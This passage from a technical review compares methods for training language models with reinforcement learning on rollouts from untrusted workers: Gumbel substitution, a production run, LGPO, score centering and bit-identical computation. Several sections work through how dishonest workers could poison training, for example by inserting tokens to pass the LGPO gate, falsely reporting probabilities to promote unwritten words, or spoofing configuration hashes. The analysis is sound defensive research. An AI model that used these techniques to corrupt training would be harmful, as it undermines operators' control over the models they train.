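Under strong mismatch, substitution came within about 0.02 of the correction that had the true probabilities. In the longer run at the lower learning rate, uncorrected training collapsed, while substitution was still stable when the run ended after 323 steps. With one or two seeds per setting, a difference of 0.02 means little, but the difference between a stable run and a collapsed one is hard to attribute to chance.

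The 8-bit result is less favorable to substitution and will be more relevant to most operators. Substitution lowered reward by about 0.05 and accuracy on a separate test from 0.860 to 0.795. The uncorrected run also kept its variety, with an entropy of 0.387, so substitution had no visible benefit over the 120 steps.

### The production run

From October 22 to November 2, 2026, Reliquary trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 158 steps on 15.75 billion tokens. The rollouts came from 161 accounts, with up to 73 active at once, on GPUs ranging from the RTX 3090 to the B200. Training ran on a single machine with eight GPUs. Rollouts were 2.3 checkpoints old on average, and the trainer replaced 1.21% of tokens. Every gradient stayed well below the clipping threshold.

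The model improved on all eight test sets. It solved 43.6% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 17.3%, and scored 68.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, up from 64.8%. It improved most on the kinds of tasks it was trained on. Some of the improvement on other sets came from fewer answers reaching the length limit.

The run shows that a model can learn from strangers' rollouts without using their probabilities. It is much weaker evidence that substitution was responsible for the learning, because no other run trained the same model on the same data without it. In the laboratory, uncorrected training at the same learning rate also lasted longer than 158 steps. The match rate fell from 0.990 in the first 20 steps to between 0.97 and 0.98 later, mostly on instruction following and tasks with tools. Staleness explains little of the fall, and the main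 cause is unknown.

The run also did not test security. It was open to strangers, who had a financial reason to cut corners, but nobody deliberately attacked it and measured the effect on the model. An independent test would be especially valuable because the method's developers also operate the network.

### Likelihood gating leaves out the ratio

In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) separate two functions of the ratio in GRPO, which weights each token and determines which tokens the trainer clips. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model on number puzzles, setting the weights to 1 while keeping the clipping made little difference, but removing the clipping made training unstable. Setting the weights to 1 also made little difference in three variants of GRPO, but one of them, which doesn't divide advantages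 by the standard deviation, stayed stable without clipping for 300 steps.

The proposed replacement, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), uses only the current policy, π. The trainer averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens under π and drops the whole answer if the average is above −0.15 nats, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of about 0.86. Every token in the remaining answers has a weight of 1.

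Dropping the answers that the model finds most natural seems odd, but there is an argument for it. If a token's probability p changes by a small amount δ, the distribution moves by at least

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The same change therefore moves the distribution 25 times as far at a probability of 0.99 as at 0.5. Dropping answers at random at the same rate led to collapse within 100 steps, so the choice of answers matters and not just the smaller number of them.

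On four mathematics tests, LGPO averaged 26.0% against GRPO's 25.5% with one model, and 34.0% against 33.0% with another. An epoch took 2.85 hours instead of 3.37, because the trainer didn't need to recompute old log-probabilities. The method stayed stable with up to 16 updates per batch. Zhang and colleagues tested only models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and didn't test separate, asynchronous workers or dishonest ones. They expect the method to degrade when the data is far enough from the current policy.

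LGPO keeps false log-probabilities out of the update but, like recomputation with a ratio of 1, does not correct for drift or deliberate insertions. Insertions can also help an answer pass the gate. A 1,000-token answer with an average log-probability of −0.14 nats per token would normally be rejected as too likely. If the worker replaces four typical tokens with ones of probability 0.05, the average falls to −0.151 and the trainer uses the answer. LGPO therefore still needs a check on how untrusted workers sampled.

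### Score centering depends on more reported probabilities

Marek and Ryabinin remove drift with score centering, which subtracts the average push over all the tokens the worker could have drawn. Storing the worker's probability for every possible token would take about 20 terabytes for a batch of 1,024 long answers, so the worker reports only the 128 most likely tokens and the trainer fills in the rest from its own model. This approximation performed as well as the full version.

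They tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter model with increasingly coarse arithmetic in the workers. With 8-bit arithmetic, even uncorrected training was stable. When the workers also stored their intermediate results for earlier tokens in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% accuracy and truncated importance sampling reached 51%. With a coarser combination of 8-bit and 4-bit formats, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%. For a smaller model whose workers received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best when combined with a capped or masked ratio.

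All the workers in these experiments reported honestly. If they don't, score centering gives them a different kind of influence. Let μ̂(v) be the reported probability of token v, and suppose the reported distribution adds up to 1. With no ratio in the loss, a position where the worker draws y changes the logit of v by

$$A\,\big(\mathbb{1}[y=v]-\hat{\mu}(v)\big)$$

A false report can't produce an enormous weight here, because a probability lies between 0 and 1, but it can affect words that the worker never wrote. For example, a word might have a true probability of 0.05 at a point where the worker draws a different word, in a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58. If the worker reports the unwritten word's probability honestly, that word's logit rises by 0.03. If the worker reports 0.95 instead, the logit rises by 0.55. With an ordinary importance ratio, the worker could directly promote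 a word only by writing it in a right answer.

In the example with "thus" and "so", each with a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of +1, the worker can report probabilities of 0 for "thus" and 1 for "so". Over 1,000 draws, this raises the logit of "thus" by 500, compared with at most 375 under a stop-gradient cap of 2. An operator who keeps the generating checkpoint can avoid this by computing the whole distribution on trusted machines, but this has the same limits as recomputing single log-probabilities.

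### Bit-identical computation

If generation and training software produced the same bits, a trusted node could recompute the exact sampling probability from the generating checkpoint. The worker's report would then be redundant, and any difference between the reported and recomputed values would indicate a fault or a forgery.

Developers have achieved this within their own systems. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a demonstration with a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which engineers matched every calculation in the forward pass between vLLM and a training program. Reward was higher than in a run without matching, but training took 2.4 times as long. The system ran on one machine and alternated between generation and training.

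Splitting a model over several graphics cards also causes difficulty, because it changes the order of additions. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) solves this by fixing the order within and across cards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes calculations that match across pre-training, later training and generation within one developer's software.

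Matching the calculations used in generation and training now slows training less than it once did. In *IsoExec*, Jiang (2026) matched them for a 35-billion-parameter model on eight H100 cards, and each step took 25% longer than usual. Matching didn't meaningfully improve reward over 50 steps, though a mismatch that isn't caused by forgery may take longer than that to do harm. Matching doesn't remove staleness, but Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that importance sampling without clipping can correct for staleness once the calculations match.

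IsoExec checks that both sides agree by comparing hashes of a list of settings that affect rounding. This works when the machines have one owner, but a dishonest worker could send the expected hash while running something else, so the operator would have to check the computed values instead. The operator would also have to restrict the hardware, because Reliquary accepts cards several generations apart, while IsoExec's published example specifies routines for one generation of Nvidia chips. Support for the next generation was still only planned.

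If workers sampled with assigned random numbers, exact computation would also let a verifier with the generating checkpoint reject any token that doesn't match its own. A worker could no longer hide a changed digit within a tolerance for rounding, but it could still withhold whole groups. This combination of assigned random numbers and exact computation may be practical for an operator that rents identical machines from several providers, but none of these projects tested it with dishonest workers.

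The table compares the requirements for workers. "Tested" means that somebody attacked the method on purpose and measured the trained model.

| Method | What the worker must send | What the worker must run | Tested against dishonest workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel substitution | tokens | assigned noise and a fixed version of vLLM, on almost any card | no, though strangers took part in production |
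| LGPO | tokens | no special requirement | no |
| Score centering | tokens and 128 probabilities per position | software that reports those probabilities | no |
| Bit-identical computation | tokens and the checkpoint's version | the trainer's exact calculations on supported hardware | no |
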